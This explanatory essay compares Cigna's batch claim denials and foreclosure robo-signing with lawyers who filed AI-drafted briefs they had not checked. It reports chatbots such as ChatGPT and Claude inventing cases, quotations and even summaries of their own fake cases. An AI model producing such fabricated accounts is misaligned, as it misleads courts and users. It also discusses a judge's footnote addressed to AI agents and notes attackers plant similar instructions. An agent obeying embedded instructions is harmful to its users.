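In many states, a doctor employed by a health insurer must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors were rejecting claims very quickly, in batches. Cigna used a list called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, which matches tests and treatments with the conditions for which Cigna will pay for them. When a doctor's office submits a claim, software compares the procedure code with the diagnosis code. If they match, the claim can go through automatically. If they don't, the software adds the claim to a batch of proposed denials, which one of Cigna's medical directors signs electronically. Former employees said the medical directors did not open the patients' files.

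Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty denials took "all of 10 seconds". One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Even if she had worked full time on nothing else, she would have had about ten seconds for each.

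Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. It said the description of doctors denying claims without examining them was incorrect, but repeatedly declined to answer further questions.

Cigna gives a fuller defence in a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). It says that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It argues that they could work quickly because the policies already contained the medical evidence. Cigna also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Comparing two codes against a list is an algorithm by any ordinary definition, but it is a very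 simple one, far from the AI mentioned in the headline of NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed*.

Cigna's argument about speed has some merit. If a policy settles which diagnoses justify a test, a doctor can compare the two codes very quickly, and taking longer would add nothing. But in that case the doctor's signature adds nothing either, because it is useful only when a claim needs medical judgment. A doctor can't exercise much judgment in 1.2 seconds without the patient's file.

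### The litigation and California's physician rule

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They rely partly on section 1367.01(e) of the state's Health and Safety Code, which they say requires licensed physicians, not computers, to decide whether care is medically necessary. Cigna can reply that a licensed physician signed every denial, so the dispute is partly about whether signing a batch of denials counts as deciding the claims in it. A similar question arises when judges sign orders written by one side's lawyer.

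In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits. Cigna said he found nothing in their health plans that required coverage or prohibited a system like PxDx. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, three of the six named plaintiffs dropped out because they lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. The judge let the other three proceed with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to run the plans in members' interests and had violated California's Unfair Competition Law.

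Nobody has yet proved that Cigna's process was unlawful. In August 2026, the parties were still gathering evidence. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses were testifying for this case and a similar one in Connecticut at the same time. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties asked the court to let the two remaining named plaintiffs file their class certification brief by 29 October 2026, with the last reply due in March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027.

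The case against Cigna is harder to make than the case against the foreclosure signers, because Stephan's testimony contradicted his sworn statements, while Cigna's doctors swore nothing and stated in their letters only that a test was not medically necessary. Whether they did wrong depends on how much individual review the plans and state law required, and on how much each claim received. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with the state's rules.

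### Were most of the approvals correct anyway?

Both industries have argued that the underlying decisions were sound. GMAC stressed in a statement, reprinted in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer* (2010), that foreclosure starts only after many months of missed payments and failed attempts to avoid it. Bank of America announced in October 2010 that its own review had found no problems, but that it would still resubmit 102,000 affidavits.

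Most of the borrowers probably were behind on their mortgages. But an affidavit also states how much the borrower owes and who holds the loan, and the evidence that those details were accurate is weaker. The inspector general found amounts that were unsupported or mathematically wrong at both Bank of America and Chase. Investigators tested the arithmetic of seven Bank of America affidavits and found inconsistent interest calculations and discrepancies in the totals. Seven is too few to estimate an error rate, but these errors cast doubt on a finding of no problems. In Bradbury's case, the court accepted that she was liable on the loan, but the amount was still in dispute, according to Legal Newsline's *Maine SC refuses to sanction GMAC in foreclosure case*.

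Some gaps were more serious than arithmetic errors. ProPublica obtained a GMAC document about a mortgage that a defunct lender had never assigned to the company. An employee proposed swearing that the assignment had existed and been lost. It is unclear whether GMAC ever filed that statement.

There is no published error rate for Cigna either, and few complaints wouldn't mean few errors, because the company itself expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose that one in ten of the 300,000 denials was wrong, and that patients appealed at the expected rate whether or not they had a good case. Patients would then appeal 1,500 of the 30,000 wrong denials and leave 28,500 unchallenged. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but at that appeal rate 95% of wrong denials would go unchallenged whatever the error rate.

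One patient who did appeal was Nick van Terheyden, a physician. Cigna had denied his claim for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. One case can't establish how often this happened, but it illustrates the kind of mistake that results from judging claims by a list of codes and that a doctor reading the file might catch.

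Even a high rate of correct decisions would only partly answer the complaint. The courts and the states required a person to check each case to catch the exceptions, which they could not identify in advance.

### Workload and incentives

| Signer | Reported volume | Average time per document |
|---|---|---|
| Stephan at GMAC | about 10,000 a month | 60 seconds available |
| Wells Fargo signers | up to 600 a day | 48 seconds available |
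| Bank of America document staff | up to 50 an hour | 72 seconds available |
| One Cigna medical director | 121,000 in two months | 10 seconds available |
| Cigna medical directors overall | over 300,000 in two months | 1.2 seconds spent |

The times available are overestimates, because they assume eight-hour days with no other work. Even a perfectly attentive person could not have verified a foreclosure affidavit in a minute, so this case hardly requires the explanations Bainbridge, Parasuraman and others give for why people stop checking when they could check. For the same reason, the lesson on automation bias that helped Skitka's students a little would not have helped Stephan.

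The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) provides the strongest evidence that workload was itself a cause. Signers at the bank told upper management that they could not handle the volume, and several objected to swearing that they had verified things they had not. In March 2008 management cut the time for processing affidavits from 5–7 days to 1–2 days. Signers received their affidavits at nine in the morning, had to return them by noon, and were encouraged by email to set aside 30 minutes a day for signing. They often had more than 100 to sign, which in 30 minutes allows less than 18 seconds each.

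A midlevel manager then decided that she and her staff would spend two weeks reading and verifying every affidavit before signing it, to show how many people the job needed. After a few days the backlog was so large that upper management noticed and told her to go back to signing without reading. Her staff had been willing to check the documents, and could do so when they had the time.

Quotas made matters worse at Bank of America, which judged employees partly on how many documents they processed. National Mortgage News' *HUD Audits Detail 'Robo' Behavior on FHA Loans* reports that performance reviews included a figure of 50 documents an hour. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared. Even without a quota, signers can be under pressure to hurry. Stephan testified that his pay did not depend on volume and that he was following company policy,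 but 400 documents arrived every day and his team had no second signer.

Proper checking would have cost GMAC surprisingly little. At five minutes a document, about five full-time people could have handled Stephan's 10,000 a month. Cigna would have needed about 75 full-time doctors to give 300,000 claims five minutes each over two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that individual review would mean hiring many more medical directors and would add to the cost of medicine. He had a point about the cost, but it had protected patients. Processing a denial the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests on the list, so Cigna had paid for those tests until bulk signing made denying them worthwhile.

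In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. According to a company presentation, this would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, but create "a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. Some of those denials may have been medically justified, and Muney argued that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care. But whether or not a denial was justified, Cigna kept the savings if it stood, and the patient got the bill.

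Lawyers who sign AI drafts have somewhat better incentives to read them, because a false citation can lose the firm its case or client, or get it fined. The workload problem applies to them more directly. A drafting tool can multiply the documents waiting for a signature without making anyone read faster, and a firm that responds by giving each lawyer more cases may recreate Stephan's workload without setting a quota. Workload is at least easy to measure, because a firm can count the pages each lawyer signs in a week without waiting for a deposition. Nobody could tell from one of Stephan's affidavits that he hadn't read it, but when two lawyers asked how many he signed, the answer showed that he could not have read them all.

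## Lawyers who filed AI-drafted briefs they had not checked

Jeffrey Stephan had about a minute for each document he signed. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 Alabama case, two motions contained five false citations between them, and none of the lawyers checked any of the five.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first famous case of this kind, lawyers suing an airline in New York relied on decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They kept defending these decisions after the airline's lawyers pointed out that the cases did not exist, and the judge fined them $5,000. The judge also held that a fake opinion is not "existing law", which Rule 11 requires a legal argument to rest on.

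### Who read what in Johnson v. Dunn

Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system. In May 2025 Dunn's lawyers, from the large firm Butler Snow, asked the court for permission to question Johnson under oath, and then for an order making him answer written questions and produce documents. The stakes were low because both sides agreed that Dunn's lawyers would question Johnson and disagreed only about when.

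Johnson's lawyers noticed the false citations, and the judge, Anna Manasco, searched for the cases herself and could not find them. Her sanctions order, *Johnson v. Dunn* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 2025), uses sworn declarations and a hearing to reconstruct what each lawyer had done.

| Lawyer | Part in the two motions | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew Reeves, partner | Added citations from ChatGPT without looking them up | Reprimand, removal from the case, referral to the bar |
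| William Cranford, who worked under Reeves and Lunsford | Wrote both drafts, checked Reeves's additions for grammar and typing errors, signed and filed | The same |
| William Lunsford, partner and head of the group | Did not read the first motion; scanned the second and approved it within about 15 minutes | The same |
| Daniel Chism, associate | Received drafts by email but did not review them | None |
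| Lynette Potter, attorney | Knew nothing about the motions; Cranford put her name on one by mistake | None |

Cranford told the court that he did not typically check citations that his supervisors added. Lunsford said that in their group, whoever added a citation was expected to make sure it was right, and that he would not have expected Cranford to check a senior lawyer's additions. This rule left all the checking to the person who had introduced the error. In the first motion, Reeves's additions appeared as marked changes, so Cranford could see which citations were new.

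Manasco thought that even a spot check would have exposed the problem. It would have if the lawyer had opened the cases, but three of the five citations used the names of real decisions. A search for *Kelley v. City of Birmingham*, for example, finds a 1939 appeal about a traffic offence, which might have satisfied a hurried lawyer who only wanted to know whether the case existed.

Lunsford also said that in over a decade he had never known Reeves to add a citation without validating it. Manasco was unimpressed, because Lunsford had not described any way he would have found out if Reeves had. But Lunsford may well have been right. Butler Snow paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings by the lawyers involved, and its team of 28 lawyers found no other fabricated ones. This looks very much like automation complacency, except that the lawyers trusted a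 colleague instead of a machine. Reeves's citations had apparently been sound for years, and his colleagues had stopped checking them.

The two lawyers who escaped sanctions had not read any part of either motion, although their names appeared in the signature blocks. Manasco found no sign that Chism had let anyone use his signature, and he supervised nobody. She cited *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, in which a Wyoming court sanctioned lawyers who had never received a copy of the motions but had delegated their signatures. A lawyer's name in a signature block can evidently mean anything from having checked the motion to merely working at the firm, and a judge reading the motion can't tell which. Butler Snow had no policy on whose names should appear there.

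### Why the judge rejected a fine and spared the firm

Rule 11 did not apply because both motions concerned discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. The rule has excluded such motions since 1993. Alabama's rule on candour to the court covers only false statements that a lawyer makes knowingly. Manasco could therefore rely only on the court's inherent power to punish misconduct, which requires bad faith or its equivalent.

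Manasco found that all three lawyers had met that standard. The finding is easy to accept for Reeves, who knew that ChatGPT could invent cases and that firm policy restricted its use. It is more debatable for Cranford, whose failure to check his boss's additions looks more like ordinary carelessness. Manasco reasoned that checking would have taken so little effort that not checking at all showed indifference to the truth.

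Other courts had mostly imposed fines of $500 to $5,000. If fines and embarrassment worked, Manasco wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite". But many more lawyers were using AI by 2025, so there could have been many cases even if the fines had prevented some. She also argued that a fine has little effect when the client keeps the lawyer on, and a representative of Alabama's attorney general had told her that Lunsford remained the office's counsel of choice. She overrode that preference by removing the three lawyers from the case. She ordered them to send her decision to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case, and to every lawyer at their firm. She did not suspend them, partly because Morgan Lewis had found nothing else wrong.

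Butler Snow pointed out that the legal propositions in the motions were correct and that real cases supported them. Judge Manasco refused to reduce the sanctions for this "stroke of pure luck". She thought a reduction would encourage lawyers who already felt sure of the law to let AI supply the citations. She had a point, since those lawyers are the least likely to look anything up. Even though the law was correct, the judge and the opponent still had to spend time searching for cases that did not exist.

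Manasco released the firm because it had acted reasonably. In June 2023 it had emailed all its lawyers a warning that AI output could look perfectly researched and be wholly wrong. Its policy required lawyers to get written permission to use AI for research and to check the results fully. The firm also benefited from the gap in Rule 11. That rule makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional, but under the inherent power, the court could sanction the firm only if the firm itself had acted in something like bad faith.

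Yet the firm's rules covered the use of AI much better than they covered signing. Cranford had not used AI, so a policy on using it gave him little reason to check anything. After the hearing began, Butler Snow's general counsel conceded that the firm needed to make clear that junior lawyers must verify what they sign, even when a senior lawyer sends it. The firm said it would also check every citation before filing, whatever its source, which would have caught all five bad citations.

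### Reviews that missed the errors

In Lunsford's group, the lawyer who added a citation was the only one expected to check it. Two filings that came before judges in 2026 contained false material even though the lawyer responsible for each had asked colleagues to check the draft.

On 6 May 2026 Jason Greaves, a partner at Binnall Law Group, filed a motion to stop the questioning of his client, a former Homeland Security official, in a lawsuit over the Trump administration's mass layoffs. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026), Greaves had drafted the motion with Claude because of "tight time constraints" and sent it to an associate for fact-checking. He also looked at the cited cases to confirm in general that they applied. The quotations were invented, and he admitted that he had not checked them.

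Two people had therefore handled the draft after the AI wrote it. Greaves's review seems to have been enough to catch an irrelevant case, but it could not catch a false quotation in a relevant one. A request to check the facts doesn't clearly cover quotations, and an associate might reasonably think the partner who chose the cases had already read them.

Richard Rollo, of the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger, knew more about AI than most lawyers. He chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of an AI search tool (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). He used the tool to draft and condense arguments in a January 2026 brief and left the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal. He then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself or looking at the citations again after their check.

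The other side reported the errors, and Rollo filed a corrected brief the next day. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery ordered him to explain himself and noted that the correction had removed quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The corrected brief still cited one decision for a general statement about the financial interests of fiduciaries, people who manage assets or companies for others. That decision concerned the use of company money for personal benefit and did not contain the statement. Rollo also complained that his opponents should have raised the errors with him before telling the court. The judge replied that there was nothing to negotiate about false citations, and that a lawyer could not satisfy the duty to check by relying on a paralegal.

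In November 2026 she ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself, Brinsa reports. She spared the firm because its policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and more than 200 employees had completed its training, which she treated as exceptional circumstances. There is a case for rewarding firms that take precautions, because a firm that expects punishment regardless has less reason to train anyone. But a written policy and a training course are hardly exceptional at a large law firm in 2026, and Binnall had an AI policy too. If these safeguards are enough to spare a firm, large firms will rarely be held jointly responsible and will have little reason to check whether their lawyers follow the policy.

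Rollo's correction also suggests that a lawyer who learns of one false citation may not check the rest, which makes careful review harder than it might seem. In a similar Oregon case, according to *Use of AI hallucinated cases results in 100K in penalties*, a California lawyer responded to a sanctions motion with a notice of corrections that deleted some invented quotations and removed the quotation marks from others, but left in the false statements of law. The court fined the lawyer $15,500 for 15 non-existent cases and eight fabricated quotations.

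A Kansas patent case shows that a lawyer can read a brief in full without verifying it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) recounts that Cooper, the local counsel, received drafts from Texas colleagues on the day they were due. He read them in full and understood the arguments, but he did not check the quotations or citations because none caught his attention. One of the Texas lawyers never looked at the documents before the team filed them. Cooper did much more work than that colleague but caught no more of the false citations, because he relied on errors being noticeable as he read.

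### False citations from both sides

Opponents with a reason to look for mistakes exposed the errors in the Alabama and Delaware cases. *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* shows the limits of relying on opponents to do this. Tom Withers, a lawyer, claimed that a Mississippi city had not paid him properly for his work on another case. His lawyers and the city's lawyers both filed papers with citations that AI had invented.

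On 8 June 2026 Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case, leaving both sides without lawyers, and barred two of the four from the district's courts for two years. She blamed their "practice of blindly relying on technology", according to Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case*. 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI, Cancels Trial* quotes her calling the case a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubber-stamp". The fines totaled $8,000, according to Mealey's *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (2026).

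If lawyers on both sides stop reading the cited cases, only the judge and the judge's clerks might notice an error. Aycock described the situation as unusual, and one case doesn't show a trend. But a check by opposing lawyers depends on whether they read the cases themselves, and they can buy the same AI tools.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-fabricated material. It contained 712 decisions from around the world at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin was adding two or three a day in September and five or six by December. At December's pace, the total would have passed 2,400 by December 2026, though this is an extrapolation.

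Many of the false citations came from people representing themselves, so the figure is not a count of careless lawyers. These litigants also certify what they file, but they often have no access to a good legal database and no training in using one.

The database also leaves out false citations that nobody detected, because a case can enter it only after someone notices the problem and a judge writes about it. In a case described by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the judge was already drafting an order about a company's false citations when the other side's response arrived, flagging only one invented quotation. If the judge had been less attentive, that quotation might have been the only problem anyone noticed. Wrong accounts of real cases are even harder to spot than outright inventions, so the database probably misses more of them.

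Nobody can calculate an error rate from the count of decisions, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted papers people filed. There were roughly 640 decisions in 2025. If people had filed a hypothetical one million AI-assisted papers that year, about one in 1,560 would have led to such a decision. If they had filed a hypothetical 50,000, the rate would have been about one in 78. The growth in the count could reflect more use of AI, more careful opponents or more judges willing to write about the problem, and very likely reflects all three.

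Morgan Lewis's review comes closer to a proper measurement, because it covered every citation in a defined set of filings, whether or not anyone had complained. But the lawyers had sworn they did not use public chatbots to find citations for those filings, so the review can't show how often AI-drafted briefs are wrong.

### How courts have punished lawyers

The largest payments have mostly compensated opponents for the time they spent exposing false citations. An Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay the other side's lawyers a combined $59,500, Bloomberg Law reports. In Massachusetts, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Five days before Aycock's order, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, went further and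 suspended two immigration lawyers, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

Penalties have not risen steadily. The $2,500 fine Rollo received in November 2026 would have been ordinary in early 2025, before Manasco declared such sums inadequate. Prompt honesty seems to help a good deal. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware imposed no sanction on a lawyer who disclosed his errors quickly and took full responsibility, while the Oregon court complained that the lawyer before it had not been "adequately forthcoming, candid, or apologetic". Rollo's case does not fit this pattern well, because he was defensive at first and still received a light penalty, although he later accepted full responsibility.

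Courts also disagree about local counsel, who file papers for out-of-town colleagues. A Florida court fined one who had taken no part in the drafting. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers but spared the local counsel, who took responsibility, though he said he had received the brief at the last minute. The Florida approach better fits the idea that a signature certifies a filing. A late draft explains why a lawyer didn't check it, but the court still relied on the signature, and the lawyer could have asked for more time.

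### Answering the judge from a phone

*Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone* (Wilkins, 2026) describes Tom Applewhite's appearance before Judge Nancy Rosenstengel in Illinois on 12 November 2026. He represented a worker who accused U.S. Steel of disability discrimination. Whenever the judge asked a question, he typed on his phone, waited and read out what appeared. He told her at first that he was putting notes into a system that pulled up his record, and she let him continue because she valued accuracy. When he later readily admitted that it was AI, she told him to argue the case himself, but he kept using it.

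Davis (2026) reports in *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* that Rosenstengel found, in her order of 30 November, that he was "almost entirely dependent" on AI to address the court. She did not sanction him, but she banned lawyers and people representing themselves from using AI while presenting arguments or during trial. They may still use it to prepare written filings, which they must check as usual.

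Rosenstengel objected that Applewhite showed no sign of assessing whether the answers were accurate or helped his client. She did not say that any of them were wrong, as Raw Story's *'Almost entirely dependent'* (2026) points out. A lawyer with a written draft can check it, even if many don't, but Applewhite had to answer within seconds while a judge waited, so he had hardly any chance to check. This put him closer to the position of Bainbridge's plant operators, who have to judge a computer's output in real time.

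Applewhite told Reuters that he had used the tool responsibly, and that it worked offline, drew on ten years of his own records and made him a better attorney. That is a fair defence of using it to find a page in a large case file. Lawyers have always looked through binders when a judge asks where something is in the record, and a faster search should help the court. The ban covers this use as well as generating arguments, probably because a judge watching someone read from a phone can't tell which they are doing.

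The same order contains a footnote for "any AI agent reading this order", which the law professor Eugene Volokh reported in Reason on 2 December. It asks agents to warn anyone who seems to be seeking legal analysis during a hearing that courts generally frown on this. It also asks them to refer the person to the local rules, the rules of professional conduct and the judge in charge of the case, according to Radar Digital's *US judge bans AI in hearings and warns chatbots* (2026).

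Rosenstengel evidently assumed that software would read her order and that it might pass on a message its user had missed. The first assumption is reasonable, since lawyers already use AI to find and summarise decisions. The second is more doubtful, because the agent would need to have access to the order, recognise that its user was in a courtroom, and follow an instruction it found in a document. Developers try to make agents wary of such instructions, because attackers plant them too. Volokh thought it unclear whether the note would affect any program's behaviour, and it would probably not have reached Applewhite's offline system at all. The note is also on the last page of a 34-page ruling, where a lawyer relying on an AI summary could easily miss it.

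### Which explanations the evidence supports

Lawyers facing sanctions have blamed ignorance of what AI can do, lack of time, and trust in the tool or a colleague. Some of these explanations have been misleading. In a first letter, Rollo attributed the errors to an oversight in the paralegal's check. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake, but did not disclose that the false quotations came from AI. The Justice Department's internal investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. Judges can usually establish who opened which document, but they have much less evidence about why a lawyer left one unread.

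Ignorance was a plausible excuse in 2023, but it fits the later cases poorly. Reeves had received his firm's warnings, and Will saw no point in sending Rollo to a class on AI ethics because Rollo already led the firm's training. Greaves had a slightly better claim, since he said he had never before used an AI platform to draft a brief, but his firm had policies on it. Cranford and Lunsford, by contrast, didn't know that Reeves had used ChatGPT. Nobody disputed this, and it did not excuse them, though Cranford might well have looked up the citations from ChatGPT if Reeves had marked them.

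Some evidence suggests that time pressure contributed. Cooper got his drafts on the day they were due, and Greaves cited a tight deadline. Time pressure explains much less in Alabama. Reeves sent his changes to the second motion at about 2:45 on a Sunday morning, and Cranford filed it at 4:21 on Monday afternoon. Cranford had more than 37 hours to look up a citation, which would have taken him a few minutes. Reeves may have been too tired or busy at that hour to check his own additions, but he did not offer that as an excuse.

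Reeves first used ChatGPT for questions about diet, family trips and his son's choice of college, then for background research at work, and finally for case citations. If it had worked well for the easier tasks, he may have come to trust it and stopped expecting mistakes, as people in the experiments did with a reliable machine. But he told the court only that he had made a serious error of judgment, and since he knew about the risk, he may simply have taken a chance.

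Trust in a colleague is the best-supported explanation, because Cranford and Lunsford both described it independently of any claim about AI, and other cases fit it. Cranford trusted the partner above him, Greaves and Rollo relied on more junior staff, and Cooper relied on the lawyers who had written the drafts. Lunsford said he reviewed the second motion in less detail than he would have as the only reviewer, because Reeves had already reviewed it. A firm that responds to a false citation by adding another reviewer may therefore get less checking from its existing reviewers, unless it tells each of them which cases to open.

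## What the duty to supervise requires of lawyers

American rules make particular people at a law firm responsible for the result and mostly leave them to organise the work; none specifies which cases each reviewer must open. Federal Rule 11 lets a judge punish a bad filing. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind lawyers once a state adopts its own version. A lawyer who breaks that version can lose her licence.

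### The American duties

Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry before signing, and courts have applied it to AI without needing a new rule. Restrepo and colleagues cite the Fifth Circuit's 2026 decision in *Fletcher v. Experian* as an example. Whether an inquiry is reasonable depends on the circumstances. The committee that wrote the 1983 version of the rule listed several, including how much time the signer had and whether he depended on another lawyer. A partner can therefore rely on an associate's work to some extent, but under *Pavelic* she still has to apply her own judgment to it.

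Model Rule 1.1 requires competence, including the thoroughness and preparation that the work reasonably needs. Under a comment to the rule, lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. This duty starts earlier than Rule 11's and covers more. A lawyer who doesn't know that a chatbot can invent cases falls short of it as soon as she relies on one for research, even for a contract or a letter of advice that no judge will see. Rule 1.3 also requires reasonable diligence, which Restrepo and colleagues take to mean checking every citation, quotation and holding in an AI draft.

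Model Rule 3.3, on candour, forbids a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of law to a court or failing to correct one. Restrepo and colleagues argue that filing an invented case unwittingly is mainly a failure of competence and diligence. It becomes a failure of candour when the lawyer learns that the case is false, or has strong reason to think so, and keeps relying on it. On its own, this rule would favour lawyers who never check their cases, since they would never find out that one was false, but the duties of competence and inquiry require them to check.

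Rule 5.1, on supervising other lawyers, requires a firm's partners to make reasonable efforts to put measures in place so that its lawyers follow the rules. Anyone who directly supervises another lawyer has a similar duty towards that lawyer's work. A supervisor is also responsible for a subordinate's violation if she ordered or approved it, or if she knew about it in time to limit the harm and did nothing. A partner does not break Rule 5.1 merely because an associate's citation turns out to be false, but if she signed the brief, she personally made the certification under Rule 11.

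The associate can't simply blame the partner either. Under Rule 5.2, junior lawyers remain responsible for their own conduct unless they follow a supervisor's reasonable answer to a debatable question of professional duty, and whether a case exists isn't debatable.

Rule 5.3 extends the duty to supervise to people who aren't lawyers, such as paralegals and outside contractors. In 2012 the ABA changed the rule's heading from "nonlawyer assistants" to "nonlawyer assistance", which makes it easier to apply to software. But a lawyer can't supervise software in quite the same way as an assistant. A supervisor can ask a paralegal whether she opened a case, and will usually get an honest answer. One of the lawyers in *Mata* asked ChatGPT to summarise the cases it had cited, and it invented the summaries too. Supervising a tool means choosing it carefully, limiting what it does and checking what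 it produces.

### Opinion 512 and the evidence it assumes

The ABA applied these duties to AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, but state bars and courts cite it often. Under the opinion, lawyers should have a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations", which they may get from someone with more expertise. The right amount of review depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer may check less if earlier testing of the tool gave her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

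This makes sense in principle, because a tool that reformats a table needs less checking than one that finds precedents. But Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, objects that lawyers have almost no evidence from which to choose the right amount. Published studies measure how often a few tools failed at one point in time, but not how serious the errors were or how easily a reviewer would notice them. A lawyer who finds that a tool summarises short documents reliably may wrongly assume that it is equally good at drafting arguments from long ones. The tool may also change while keeping the same product name.

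A lawyer's own tests of an AI tool will rarely be large enough to show that it seldom produces false citations. Suppose she checks 50 of the tool's citations and finds no false ones. If 6% of its citations were false, she would still get a clean result about one time in twenty, so she can't confidently rule out a rate that high. To rule out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, she would need to check about 3,000 citations without finding an error, which is more than Morgan Lewis's whole team checked for Butler Snow after *Johnson v. Dunn*.

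The sliding scale may not matter much for citations in court papers, because newer rules tend to require lawyers to check them all. In March 2026, New York's court system adopted a policy, in force since 1 June, that includes a model rule that judges may adopt. Where a judge has adopted it, anyone who uses AI for a filing must "carefully review" the result and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated material. By signing the filing, they certify that the review took place. The rule also covers people without a lawyer, who may have used AI because they had no other help.

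Williams thinks that New York's courts and bar associations have substituted procedure for evidence. In 2026, for example, a state bar ethics committee doubted whether lawyers could supervise a tool they didn't understand, but still told them to vet tools for reliability. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, the Mississippi case in which the judge removed all four lawyers, one firm already had a written policy requiring independent verification. Williams argues that the policy didn't specify how much verification the tool and task required. That seems a weak explanation of the case, since a rule to open every cited case would have been enough, and lawyers can follow it without knowing the tool's error rate. His objection is stronger for summaries and analysis, where nobody can check everything and the lawyer has to decide where to look.

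The Northern District of Texas instead requires lawyers to disclose on a brief's first page that they used generative AI to prepare it. This may prompt an opponent or a law clerk to look up the citations, but the disclosure will become less informative as more lawyers use AI. In a survey that Williams cites, about 40% of professional organisations were using it in 2026.

### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

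The leading English authority is the High Court's *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which also decided *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. Other judges had referred the lawyers in both cases to a Divisional Court, a panel of two or more High Court judges that can enforce lawyers' duties to the court.

Frederick Ayinde challenged a London council's refusal to house him while it reviewed his case. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, represented him and hired Sarah Forey, then a pupil (trainee) barrister, to write and sign the grounds of his claim. She cited five cases that did not exist. She also wrote that the law required the council to provide housing during a review, although the statute said only that it "may" do so.

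The council's solicitor wrote that he couldn't find the cases. Forey drafted a reply that called the mistakes "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain them. She told the law centre's paralegal that she was still learning, and asked whether the paralegal or the supervising solicitor, Victor Amadigwe, could review the draft. Amadigwe approved it with the sole instruction to change "me" and "I" to "we", so the law centre adopted an explanation that nobody there had tested. A judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

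Forey denied using AI to research or draft the claim, though she later suggested that she might have picked up AI summaries from internet searches without realising it. The Divisional Court concluded that she had either deliberately cited false cases or used AI and lied about it, and that either would be contempt of court. But it decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because such proceedings could not settle whether others had failed to supervise her. She said nobody had checked her written work during the second half of her training, which her chambers (a group of self-employed barristers who share offices and staff) disputed. The court referred her and Amadigwe to their regulators, and asked the barristers' regulator to look at her supervision as well. It found that the paralegal had done nothing wrong.

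In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from two banks. His solicitor, Abid Hussain, relied on legal research that Al-Haroun had done himself, partly with AI, and did not check it. Of the 45 citations given to the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and many of the others did not support the point made. One of the invented decisions was attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. A barrister had seen the material and advised against making the application, but apparently didn't notice, or didn't mention, that cases were fake. The court accepted that Hussain did not know the citations were false, but referred him to his regulator.

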